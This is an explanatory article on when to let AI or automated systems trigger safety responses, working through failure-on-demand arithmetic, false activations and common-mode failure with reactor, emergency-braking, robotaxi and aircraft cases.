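# Automating Safety Responses in AI-Supervised Systems: Reliability Gains and Common-Mode Failure

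## What an automated safety response is and how it can fail

An automated safety response is an action a machine takes, without waiting for a person, to stop a hazard from causing harm. For example, a reactor shuts itself down, a car brakes, or a generator disconnects from the grid. Engineers built responses like these from relays, valves and simple logic long before they added AI. Now an AI component, usually a model trained on data, monitors or controls some of the same equipment. An *AI-supervised system* is one in which such a component can trigger, choose, carry out or recommend safety actions.

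### A reactor that overheats once in ten years

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a reactor's cooling falters about once every ten years and the temperature starts to climb. An operator then has ten minutes to notice, work out what is wrong and shut off the feed. The plant's managers are considering a proposal to automate the shutdown.

Each overheating is a *demand*, an event that requires the safety response. The response must bring the reactor to a *safe state*, which here means feed closed and contents cooled, and hold it there, because a reactor can go on heating itself for a while after its feed is shut.

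A *channel* is one complete path from sensor through decision to action. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) describes the process industry's standard version, the safety instrumented system, as three parts in series: an input element such as a pressure sensor, a logic solver that applies an if-then rule, and a final element such as a shutdown valve. In the invented reactor, these would be a thermometer, a controller and a feed valve. If the managers install two channels where one would be enough, the channels are redundant.

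The *probability of failure on demand* is the chance that the response fails when a demand comes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the operator fails at one overheating in ten. Multiplying one demand per ten years by one failure per ten demands gives about one accident per century. If the automatic system fails at one overheating in a hundred, there is about one accident per thousand years. Engineers call the operator's probability of failure a *human error probability* and use it in the same calculation.

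Those numbers appear to favor the proposal, but they don't account for *spurious actions*, in which the automatic system shuts the reactor down when no shutdown is needed. If one happens every two years, the plant has five false shutdowns for each real one. Each false shutdown interrupts production, and restarting a reactor has its own hazards. Lowering the trip temperature catches more real overheating but also causes more false shutdowns, so reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

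The "one in a hundred" figure is also hard to establish, because thirty years of operation would bring only about three demands, too few to estimate it by observation. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, describes the two usual alternatives. For hardware, engineers measure how often components fail at random. For software, they apply increasingly rigorous development techniques to meet a safety integrity level, a graded target for the probability of failure on demand. She argues that rigorous technique is not enough for a machine-learning model, because the model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

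Some models output a confidence score with each answer. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, the consultancy Adelard advises against treating this score as a probability or basing a reliability calculation on it, because it is at best an approximation. A claimed failure probability of one in a hundred therefore deserves much more trust for an if-then rule than for a neural network.

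### Four roles for the AI

The managers' proposal leaves open whether the automatic system contains any AI, and if so, where. There are four places to put it.

**Running the process while conventional protection guards it.** At ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, operators used to adjust two valves on a purification tower about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning model, trained by trial and error on a simulator of the plant, now adjusts them. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, engineers first reviewed the model's behaviour on the simulator, and operators then entered its recommendations by hand for six months before it controlled the valves directly. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover. Yokogawa (2023), which supplied the algorithm, announced its formal adoption the following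 year.

Rule-based limits constrain the model, and the existing alarms and interlocks (fixed rules that force equipment into a safe position when a reading crosses a limit) stayed active throughout. A Yokogawa executive told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the interlocks helped the company reassure the operators. ENEOS reports more than four years without model-related problems. This is plausible, but it is the plant's own account, given at Yokogawa's conference and reported in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored. It also provides evidence about the controller but hardly any about the interlocks. In this role, the AI's mistakes place extra demands on the interlocks, so a controller that rarely upsets the tower rarely triggers them.

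Tesla's automatic emergency braking detects a hazard and triggers the brakes, and in October 2021 it malfunctioned. Tesla described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*, its defect notice to the US road-safety regulator. A communication disconnect made the neural networks that process video on one chip run inconsistently. The networks could then register a negative velocity for another vehicle, and the car could warn of a collision, or brake for one, when none was coming. On a busy road, a spurious action like this can cause the kind of crash the brake is meant to prevent. Justia's *TESLA MODEL Y 2021* (2021), a copy of the regulator's recall data, lists 11,728 vehicles as potentially affected, all on the same software version.

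The process industry is much more cautious about giving AI this role. Myklebust and colleagues expect AI to be used inside a safety function only in rare cases. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies advise in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) that industrial sites almost certainly should not let large language models make safety decisions.

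**Choosing among responses.** After a collision, a driverless Cruise car could stop or pull over. Cruise's filing with NHTSA describes a Collision Detection Subsystem that chose between them based on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. In San Francisco in October 2023, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian who was lying on the ground in its path. According to the company's account, reported by Fortune (2023), the system misclassified the collision as a side impact and the car tried to pull over, dragging the person forward.

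The system detected the collision and carried out its chosen manoeuvre correctly, but it chose the wrong manoeuvre. Pulling over is a safe response to most crashes, but in this one it caused harm. Cruise conceded in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* that the wrong post-collision response could increase the risk of injury. The subsystem may have used hand-written rules rather than a trained model to choose, but any system that classifies accidents can misclassify one.

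**Advising a person who acts.** At Chevron's El Segundo refinery, according to ManufacturingTomorrow, a Honeywell AI guidance system starts up when a reading reaches a critical alarm limit and displays recommended actions on the operator's console. The description is promotional, so the promised cut in alarm fatigue is best read as a sales claim. With a system like this, the operator in the invented plant would still have ten minutes and still close the valve, but would read a suggestion first. The calculation would still include the probability of human error, which may fall if the advice is good or rise if the operator stops checking it.

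Adelard instead sorts AI systems by how much autonomy they have: information, advice, limited control, or full autonomy. That scale is useful for judging how hard a system will be to understand, but not for determining what happens when it fails. A model that moves a single valve counts as "limited control" whether the valve trims the level in a tower or shuts down a reactor. A mistake in trimming the tower level is a nuisance that the interlocks can catch, while a mistake in shutting down the reactor may have no other safeguard to catch it.

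### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the managers buy two channels for the reactor. Each has its own thermometer and controller, but both controllers close the same feed valve. If that valve sticks open, neither channel can shut off the feed. The valve is a *single point of failure*, one component whose failure alone defeats the response. An engineer can find it by going through the drawings and checking what would happen if each part failed alone, and can remove it by adding a second valve.

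So the managers fit a second valve, and every part of the response now has a duplicate. The response can still fail. A technician might calibrate both thermometers against the same faulty reference, so that both read twenty degrees low. Or both controllers might run the same trained model, and the next overheating might be unlike anything in its training data. When one cause makes several channels fail in the same way at once, it is called a *common-mode failure*. A third identical channel would hardly help, because the technician would miscalibrate that one too. A better safeguard is to use channels that work on different principles, such as a pressure switch beside the thermometers. This is called *diversity*.

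People often confuse single points of failure with common-mode failures, and textbooks don't always make the distinction clear. University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* gives a good list of shared causes, such as vibration, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance, but then describes such a failure as "creating a single point of failure". That is reasonable as a figure of speech, since one cause is enough, but it obscures the fact that duplicating a component fixes a single point of failure and does little to prevent a common-mode failure.

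Many standards use the wider term "common-cause failure". A *Technical Note* in *Nuclear Safety* reports that the term has no standard definition and means different things to different people. The International Atomic Energy Agency's definition, as quoted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers any failure of two or more parts of a plant from a single event or cause. The International Electrotechnical Commission's definition adds a mechanism, in which some event triggers a hidden deficiency from design, manufacture or maintenance.

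That mechanism explains why a shared flaw is worse in some systems than in others. Thousands of Teslas had the same hidden flaw, but the disconnect that triggered it arose separately in each car, so there was no reason for them all to brake at the same moment. If two channels on one reactor share a flaw, the overheating triggers it in both within the same minute.

The NRC's *Item C-13*, an entry on the commission's list of generic safety concerns, originally covered failures of identical components in near-identical conditions. The commission's advisers later widened it to include other multiple failures that checking one component at a time cannot predict. One source of such failures is the use of the same sensors for both control and protection, which is especially important when an AI controls the process. If the AI running a reactor and the interlock protecting it read the same thermometer,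 a falsely low reading leads the AI to overheat the reactor and keeps the interlock from tripping. The design drawing shows the interlock as independent of the AI, even though both rely on that thermometer.

In the remaining kind of failure, nothing breaks at all. Imagine that the site has twelve of these reactors, and that all of them vent into one flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. The flare can take three at a time. One afternoon the site's cooling water runs short, all twelve temperatures climb, and all twelve safety systems do exactly what their designers intended. Twelve reactors vent into a flare built for three. Each response was correct, and together they caused harm. (The real cases come largely from power grids, where generators disconnect to protect themselves.)

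Engineers will never find this problem by looking for faulty components. More reliable components make it worse, because the more reliably each reactor trips, the more certain it is that all twelve will vent together. Using different kinds of sensors won't help much either, since the sensors were right. The remedy has to be coordinating the units or giving them a bigger flare.

### When the operator cannot tell what happened

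Opaque behaviour is a separate problem that can affect even a response that works perfectly. Suppose the automatic system on the reactor is a trained model that controls several valves. When the temperature climbs, the model opens the feed for twenty seconds because the cold liquid will absorb heat. This may be an excellent response, but the operator sees feed going into an overheating reactor, concludes that the system is malfunctioning and stops it.

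Adelard describes this difficulty in general terms. An AI system may pursue a good plan whose early steps are so unconventional that a human or an automatic monitor cannot distinguish them from a failure, and so intervenes. The intervention then causes a response that would have worked to fail. But an operator who has learned to tolerate strange behaviour will let a real failure continue. A probability of failure on demand calculated for the machine alone does not account for either outcome.

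The problems continue after the reactor has cooled. CISA and its partners list longer recovery times among the drawbacks of a model that nobody can explain, because staff struggle to diagnose the error or audit the decision. More console messages would not necessarily solve this. When a Tesla braked in 2021 with no collision risk present, it sounded a chime and displayed a warning that it had detected one. The warning could hardly have identified the mistake, because a system able to recognize it would not have braked.

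### What the operator was contributing

An operator who misses one overheating in ten is an unreliable channel, but one that shares very little with the software. The operator notices problems through different senses, has different training, and performs badly at different times. Human errors are not fully independent either, because two operators who learned from the same manual and look at the same misleading display can make the same mistake. But twelve copies of a program share every flaw, while one operator's tiredness doesn't make the operator at the next reactor tired.

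Shared flaws do not necessarily raise the average number of accidents across the twelve reactors. If software fails at one overheating in a hundred where people failed at one in ten, the average falls tenfold, however the failures cluster. But the failures can now happen together, such as when the cooling water runs short. The loss is more direct for redundant channels on one reactor, because a shared flaw removes the protection that the second channel was there to provide. Anyone deciding whether to automate therefore has to ask when the harm from shared errors would outweigh the benefit of removing human error.

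## Deciding whether a machine should act without waiting for a person

The decision starts with a single unit consisting of one reactor, one operator and one proposed shutdown system. An engineer needs to know how much time a person would have to respond, how clearly a machine can recognise the hazard, whether there is a safe state to reach, what the consequences of a spurious action would be, and whether anyone could undo it. Time comes first because it can settle the decision on its own. If the operator has two hours, automating the shutdown probably isn't worthwhile.

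### Minutes available and minutes needed

An operator has to notice the alarm, work out what it means and act, and then the plant needs time to respond. The best-known numbers for working out what an alarm means come from Swain and Guttmann (1983), whose *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (NUREG/CR-1278) set out a method called THERP for the US nuclear regulator. The handbook estimates the chance that a control-room crew has still not diagnosed an abnormal event a given number of minutes after the first clear signal. The median estimate falls from 1.0 at one minute to 0.1 at ten, 0.01 at twenty and 0.001 at thirty, then more slowly to 0.0001 at an hour.

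The operator of the hypothetical reactor, who has ten minutes and fails one time in ten, matches this curve almost exactly. In practice the figure is a little optimistic. The curve covers only diagnosis, so an analyst first subtracts the time needed to act. If closing the feed takes two minutes, the operator has eight minutes to think. Swain and Guttmann's curve also describes a whole crew rather than a single operator. For a second event close behind the first, they shift the curve ten minutes later, which leaves almost no chance of diagnosing that event within ten minutes.

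The curve is based largely on expert judgement. The handbook gives the ten-minute value an error factor of 10, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.01 and 1. The curve's overall shape, in which extra minutes help a great deal at first and then hardly at all, is more believable than any single point on it.

Nuclear designers follow the simpler convention that a plant should need no operator action for roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault. The UK regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) call for automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. Under the American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, designers add up minimum times for diagnosis and for operating the controls, so they can sometimes count on an earlier action. Both approaches limit how soon designers can assume an operator will act, but operators may still act sooner.

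In layer of protection analysis, process plant engineers estimate accident frequency by multiplying the rate of demands by the failure probability of each independent safeguard. An operator answering an alarm usually counts as one safeguard with a failure probability of 0.1. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001) allows that value when the action is simple and documented, the indications are clear, and the operator has ten minutes to respond.

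The plant can claim this credit only if someone is at the console with a written procedure and practice in using it, and if the alarm doesn't depend on the sensor whose fault started the trouble. It can't claim the credit for an operator facing forty alarms at once. Even for a well-trained operator with half an hour to spare, analysts normally assume a failure probability of 0.1, not the 0.001 on the THERP curve.

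Drivers often have less time to respond than control-room curves cover. A car travelling at 62 mph and braking hard, at about 8 metres per second squared, needs 48 metres to stop, so it must start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would reach a stationary obstacle. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?* (Green, 2000) put a surprised driver's reaction time at about 1.5 seconds. The driver must therefore notice the obstacle more than three seconds before reaching it, while a machine can wait until just before braking has to start. If the driver looks up only two seconds before impact, only the machine can prevent the collision.

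### Recognising the hazard

Automation is easiest when one measurement separates the hazard from everything else. If a reactor normally runs at 150 degrees and becomes dangerous at 200, engineers can choose from a wide range of temperatures at which to trigger an automatic shutdown. No measurement separates hazards this cleanly on a road, where harmless situations vastly outnumber dangerous ones.

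Suppose a car passes ten objects per kilometre and meets one real emergency every 100,000 kilometres, or one for every million objects. A detector that mistakes only one harmless object in a million for a threat would still brake for false alarms as often as for real emergencies.

Real detectors do make such mistakes. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a truckers' magazine, describes drivers' reports of braking triggered by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve. It also reports on a federal investigation into certain Freightliner trucks, opened in May 2023 after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle in the road. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* cites 758 complaints of phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y that NHTSA had received by May 2022. We can't calculate a rate from these complaints, because nobody knows how many drivers experienced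 false braking and never reported it, or how many miles the complainants' vehicles covered.

### Somewhere safe to go, and a way back

Stopping when in doubt is often wrong for a machine that shares space with other people, though it is a good rule for a machine tool. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn across traffic, predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, and stopped in the middle of the intersection. The Prius went straight and hit it, injuring people in both vehicles. IEEE Spectrum reports that the robotaxi's original path through the turn was feasible, so the stop created the danger. Some of the Freightliner trucks also stopped completely in a travel lane.

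An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so the best an automatic response can do is return it to stable flight. Whether closing the feed is enough for the reactor depends on its chemistry.

The harm from a false action depends on the circumstances. Braking unnecessarily on an empty street is a minor annoyance, but it can kill someone if a lorry is following too closely. The average harm across all false actions can therefore be small even when a few of them do severe harm.

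A mistaken automatic response does less damage if it can be reversed. An operator can reopen a feed valve within minutes, but if the machine injects a chemical that stops the reaction, the batch is lost. This favours a graduated response in which the machine throttles the feed first, closes it if the temperature keeps climbing, and injects the chemical only as a last resort. An irreversible automatic response can still be justified when a person would have too little time to act. The Soviet Yak-38 jump jet ejected its pilot automatically if it rolled too far while hovering, which was defensible because the pilot had too little time to pull the handle.

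### What emergency braking has achieved

Automatic emergency braking easily passes the time test and has produced far more field evidence than any other response discussed here. Many current systems use trained models to interpret camera images, but the crash studies don't separate these systems from simpler designs.

The largest recent study is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), from PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. The non-profit MITRE ran the analysis, matching equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49.1% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55.3% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 41.8% for fatal or serious ones. PARTS suggests the last figure is lower because the worst crashes often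 involve high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems weren't built to handle.

Nobody recorded how far each car had travelled, so the analysts needed a stand-in for exposure to traffic. They used crashes in which someone else hit the car from behind, on the assumption that emergency braking doesn't affect these. In its simplest form, before adjustment for things like weather and driver age, the estimate is

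reduction = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with the system) ÷ (striking ÷ struck, without it).

Using struck crashes to measure exposure is standard practice, and PARTS cites comparisons with actual mileage to support it. But the obvious harm from false braking is that the car behind hits you, and this method counts that crash as exposure. Suppose a group of cars has 100 striking crashes and 100 struck ones without the system, and 56 striking crashes and 110 struck ones with it, with false braking causing the extra ten. The formula would report a 49% reduction in striking crashes when the real one is 44%, and the ten extra crashes would not be reported as harm. This design can therefore measure the benefit of emergency braking but not the harm from its false alarms, though the example is not evidence that such an error has occurred.

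Self-driving cars provide some evidence on this question. A 2023 IEEE Spectrum article put their rate of rear-end collisions at roughly twice that of human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared police-reportable crashes per mile for Waymo's driverless cars with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

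The newer result deserves more weight for today's Waymo cars, since it uses mileage and defines its comparison. But it depends on researchers reading incident narratives and judging which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to police. It also covers an entire driving system, which may brake more smoothly than a human long before any emergency, so it doesn't show that an automatic emergency brake added to a human-driven car is safe.

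PARTS also can't separate the effect of automatic braking from the effect of warning the driver. Every car in the study with emergency braking also had a forward collision warning, so the 49.1% is the effect of both together. Someone deciding whether to automate needs to know how much the braking adds. An older study, *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (Cicchino, 2017), found a 27% reduction in striking crashes with a warning alone and 50% with both. If those figures still hold, a warning alone provides slightly more than half of the benefit, and automatic braking adds the rest by not waiting for the driver to react.

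The evidence for lane systems is similar but weaker. PARTS estimated that a warning alone reduced road-departure crashes by 2%, which was not statistically significant, and that the reduction was 5.3% when the car could also steer itself back into its lane. The confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap, and the study recorded which systems each car was built with but not whether the driver had turned them off.

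Pedestrians are harder to detect, which may be why pedestrian braking reduced frontal crashes with people on foot, bicycles and the like by only 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%).

Studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its sister organisation provide a useful check because they use different measures. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports an IIHS finding that pickups with emergency braking rear-ended other vehicles 43% less often per registered vehicle year. That comparison doesn't rely on struck crashes, and its result is close to the PARTS figure.

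Insurance claims show a smaller reduction. A Highway Loss Data Institute study of Mazda cars, announced by Mazda (2026), found that the basic package of warning and braking was associated with 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property. The gap is less concerning because those claims include parking scrapes and other crashes that forward braking could not prevent.

### The fight over the American braking rule

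Nearly every new car in the US now has automatic emergency braking, mostly because of a voluntary pledge by automakers. The pledge set a low standard. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that a car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph. NHTSA's rule, FMVSS 127, is much stricter. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph.

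NHTSA issued its rule on automatic emergency braking in May 2024. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) amended the rule to clarify the warning signals and fix an error in a pedestrian test, without changing its substance. The main carmakers' association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the following month.

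In November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open to comment, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA finalises the change, although the agency titled its announcement *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

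The dispute over the automatic braking rule is about how often cars will brake unnecessarily. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a Reuters report in French translation, gives an estimated cost of $354 million a year and lifetime net benefits of $5.82 to $7.26 billion. The carmakers' association says the standard would make cars brake erratically and confuse their drivers.

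The industry has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the physics gives it some support. At 25 mph, a car can wait until 0.7 seconds before impact to brake, when hardly any driver still has a way to avoid the crash. At 62 mph, it must brake 1.7 seconds before impact. Swerving two metres sideways takes about one second at either speed, so at 62 mph a driver about to change lanes may still be in full control when the car has to brake. Stopping fully from higher speeds therefore means interrupting more drivers who would have been fine.

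FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, in which a car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars. Passing them shows very little about how the car would respond to a million different roadside objects. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which suggests that the agency doesn't consider the extent of the harm settled either.

### Waiting until the last moment

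The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System handles this trade-off better than any system in road vehicles. Fighter pilots sometimes black out in a hard turn or lose track of the ground while concentrating on a target. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When it predicts that waiting any longer would cause a crash, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

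The system's designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third, so it acts only at the last moment. A competent pilot who is flying low on purpose will almost always pull up before then, so if the system activates, the pilot probably wasn't going to pull up. Waiting also improves the system's evidence, because each second that the pilot doesn't pull up makes it less likely that they will. An automatic recovery takes a few seconds and the pilot can then resume flying, so a mistaken one usually does little harm.

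The US Air Force began fielding the system in 2014. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force's research laboratory, credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In the best-known case, a student flying over Arizona in 2016 lost consciousness in a turn. Flight video shows the aircraft diving, his instructor shouting at him to recover, and the system pulling the aircraft out of the dive.

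Unlike the braking studies, this evidence has no comparison group. Each "save" is a reconstruction of what would have happened without the system, and a count of saves leaves out false recoveries and crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, when an unconscious pilot is heading steeply for the ground, the reconstruction isn't very speculative.

The system makes explicit predictions from known aerodynamics and a stored map. It contains no trained model, so its record is not evidence that a neural network would do as well. The principle of waiting applies wherever a machine can calculate the last safe moment to act. The reactor's managers could calculate it if they had a good model of how fast the reactor heats up. A car can calculate it for a stationary obstacle, but much less well for a pedestrian who might step back.

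### When the response does the damage

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief, wildly wrong values for the angle at which the wing met the air. To guard against stray values, the flight computers used the last good reading for 1.2 seconds after detecting one. But if a second spike arrived just as that period ended, they could accept it as real. This happened, and the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall by pushing the nose down.

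Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling, and it happened again less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight Upset* (2011) reports that at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured, twelve people seriously. No AI was involved, and the stall protection responded as designed to the input it accepted.

The Bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this flaw had pitched an aircraft down. Spurious action was so rare that no realistic test programme would have observed it, yet this one instance injured over a hundred people. An engineer asking whether the action was reversible would check whether the aircraft could regain its altitude. It did so quickly, but the injuries could not be undone. This kind of failure would be harder to anticipate with a trained model, because its designers can't list the input patterns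 that would fool it as they could, in principle, list the timings of two spikes.

The Cruise pull-over of October 2023 was a different kind of failure, because the robotaxi was responding to a real collision. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 mph.

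The car's second movement fails the first test. Nothing about a car already stopped on a city street required a response within a second, and Cruise had remote staff who could have looked. Exponent, the engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. The pull-over risked large, irreversible harm to reduce the small, reversible harm of a blocked lane, though emergency services had complained about stopped robotaxis blocking traffic.

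It makes sense to test each stage of a response separately. The case for automating the braking was overwhelming, but it did not justify automating the steps that followed.

### A rule for deciding

The trade-off fits in one line. Let d be the number of demands a year, h the chance that the person fails at one, and a the chance that the automatic response fails. L is the loss if the hazard runs its course, s is the number of spurious actions a year, and C is the cost of each. With the operator alone, the plant expects to lose dhL a year. With the automatic system it expects to lose daL to missed hazards and sC to false shutdowns. So automate if

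d(h − a)L > sC.

For the reactor, suppose d = 0.1 a year, h = 0.1, a = 0.001, L = 1,000 and s = 0.2 a year. (The next section covers how engineers estimate a.) If one unit of loss is $10,000, an accident costs $10 million. The gain is 0.1 × 0.099 × 1,000 = 9.9 units a year. If a false shutdown costs 10 units, false shutdowns cost 0.2 × 10 = 2 units a year, and the managers should automate. If each one costs 100 units, perhaps because the batch sets solid in the pipes, the yearly cost is 20 units and they should not. The break-even cost is 49.5 units per false shutdown.

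This shutdown system is considerably better than the one sketched at the start, which failed one time in a hundred and tripped falsely every two years. The earlier system would gain 9 units and lose 5 or 50 to false shutdowns. Its failure probability, *a*, is ten times higher, but that only reduces the gain from 9.9 to 9, because almost all of the gain comes from removing the operator's much larger error. The earlier system is worse mainly because of its extra false shutdowns. The low failure probability that a vendor might advertise is therefore the number that matters least in this case.

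The value of h matters much more. The table combines the THERP medians with the other figures for the reactor and leaves out the time needed to act.

| Minutes to diagnose | h | Gain, d(h − a)L | Automate if C = 10? | Automate if C = 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 99.9 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.9 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.9 | No | No |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0 | No | No |

Giving the operator ten more minutes would be worth 9 units a year, nearly as much as the automatic system, and would cause no new false shutdowns. Setting the alarm to a lower temperature might provide that time, but it would cause more false alarms. A slower feed would provide the time without the extra false alarms. People comparing a human with a machine can easily overlook this option.

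The answers in the table are less certain than they look. With ten minutes available, the handbook's range for h is 0.01 to 1, so the gain could be anywhere from 0.9 to 99.9. The low end would reverse the decision to automate when C is 10, and the high end would reverse the decision not to automate when C is 100. A plant that hasn't timed its operators in drills can't be sure whether it should automate. A nuclear designer following the 30-minute convention would automate at ten minutes without doing this calculation, which is reasonable when L is enormous and nobody trusts the estimate of h.

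### What the rule leaves out

This formula assumes that a failed response does nothing, but the Cruise car's response made the harm worse. An engineer can account for this by adding a term dwM to the right-hand side, where w is the chance of answering a real demand with a harmful action and M is the extra harm. The added term helps only if somebody has thought of the harmful action in advance.

The formula also treats the person and the machine as alternatives. Usually the operator is still there after the automatic system is installed and may catch some of the demands it misses, which makes the combined failure probability lower than a. But an operator who no longer handles overheatings will get worse at handling them. The calculation should also account for the operator's own false shutdowns, because s should count only those the automatic system adds. It should include the price of the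 equipment and the hours spent testing it as well.

The losses from a false alarm and from a failure to act can fall on different people. The company that owns the reactor pays for a false shutdown, while the people next door bear much of the harm from an explosion. A car's emergency brake is meant to protect the driver in front, but the driver behind may be hurt when it brakes on a false alarm. Adding everyone's losses together can therefore lead to automation that is unfair to some of them, while counting only the owner's losses can lead to too little automation.

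The rule also compares only average costs. An accident costing $10 million once a century has the same expected cost as a $100,000 repair every year, but only the accident could bankrupt the plant. Because it uses averages, the rule gives the same answer for twelve identical reactors as for one, even if all twelve shutdown systems would fail at the same time.

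## Calculating the gain when failures are shared

The managers used 0.001 for *a*, the chance that the automatic response fails. An engineer gets such a figure by estimating how often the equipment breaks, how long a breakage stays hidden, and how often one cause breaks both channels at once. The last estimate usually matters most, and it has the weakest evidence.

### One channel

A shutdown system sits idle nearly all the time, so it can break without anyone noticing. While the reactor is running normally, a feed valve that has seized open looks the same as a working one. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and they find it by testing the channel on a schedule. Let λ be the rate of such failures and T the time between tests.

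Just after a test that finds no fault, the chance that the channel is broken is zero. It then grows almost in a straight line, to about λt after t hours and λT just before the next test. An overheating is equally likely to come at any moment in between, so the average probability of failure on demand is half the final value:

one channel = λT/2.

Suppose λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 57 years, and technicians test the channel once a year, every 8,760 hours. Then λT is 0.0175, and the average probability that the channel has failed is half that, 8.8×10⁻³. The channel would fail to respond to about one overheating in 114.

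This version assumes that the annual test finds every failure. *Reliability* (2023) adds a term for failures that the test misses, which stay hidden until somebody replaces the equipment. The guide comes from the 61508 Association, an industry group named after IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. If the test misses one failure in ten and the equipment stays in place for twenty years, the average nearly triples, to about 2.5×10⁻². According to the guide, failure rates for similar components also often differ from the norm by as much as a factor of three in either direction.

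### Two channels and the failures they share

Now the managers add a second channel, and either one can shut off the feed. If the two fail independently, the chance that both are broken t hours after a test is (λt)². Its average over the interval is (λT)²/3.

Technicians test both channels on the same day, so each channel's chance of being broken peaks at the same time, just before the next test. Squaring the one-channel average ignores this, so the result, (λT)²/4, is too low.

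For the reactor, (λT)²/3 comes to 1.0×10⁻⁴, which is 86 times better than one channel. Real pairs of channels don't do this well, because some causes break both. The *beta factor*, β, is the fraction of a channel's failures that strike all the redundant channels together. Each channel then has failures of its own at the rate (1 − β)λ, and both fail together at the rate βλ. A second channel is no help against the shared failures, so they contribute as much as they would in a single channel:

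two channels = ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand's *PFD formulas in IEC 61508* represents shared failures as an extra block in series with the redundant channels, as if the plant had one more component whose failure alone could prevent the response.

With β = 0.1, the independent term is 0.8×10⁻⁴ and the shared term is 8.8×10⁻⁴. The total is 9.6×10⁻⁴, which rounds to the managers' 0.001. Shared failures are only a tenth of each channel's failures, but they make up about nine tenths of the pair's. Adding a third channel with the same β nearly eliminates the independent term but doesn't change the shared one, so the total only falls to 8.8×10⁻⁴. However many channels the managers buy, they can't improve on a single channel by more than a factor of 1/β, which is ten here.

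Testing the two channels six months apart would help much more than adding a third channel. Technicians would still test each channel once a year, but whenever they found a fault in one, they would have to check the other for the same fault immediately. A shared failure could then stay hidden for six months at most, which halves the shared term. The total drops to about 4.9×10⁻⁴.

For this reactor, β hardly affects the decision to automate, because nearly all of the gain comes from removing the operator's errors. Shared failures can change the decision when the operator is nearly as reliable as the machine. When the operator has thirty minutes for diagnosis, the THERP median is one failure in a thousand. Two channels are barely more reliable than that if β = 0.1, and less reliable if β = 0.15.

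Shared failures also matter to a plant that must keep accidents below a fixed limit. With one overheating every ten years, the plant would have an accident about once in 100,000 years if β = 0 and about once in 10,000 years if β = 0.1.

### Two out of three

If either channel can close the feed, either can also close it by mistake. If each channel causes one false shutdown every ten years, the pair causes one every five years, the 0.2 a year in the managers' calculation. The managers could prevent nearly all false shutdowns by requiring both channels to agree. But then one broken channel could block a real shutdown, and the response would fail about twice as often as it would with a single channel.

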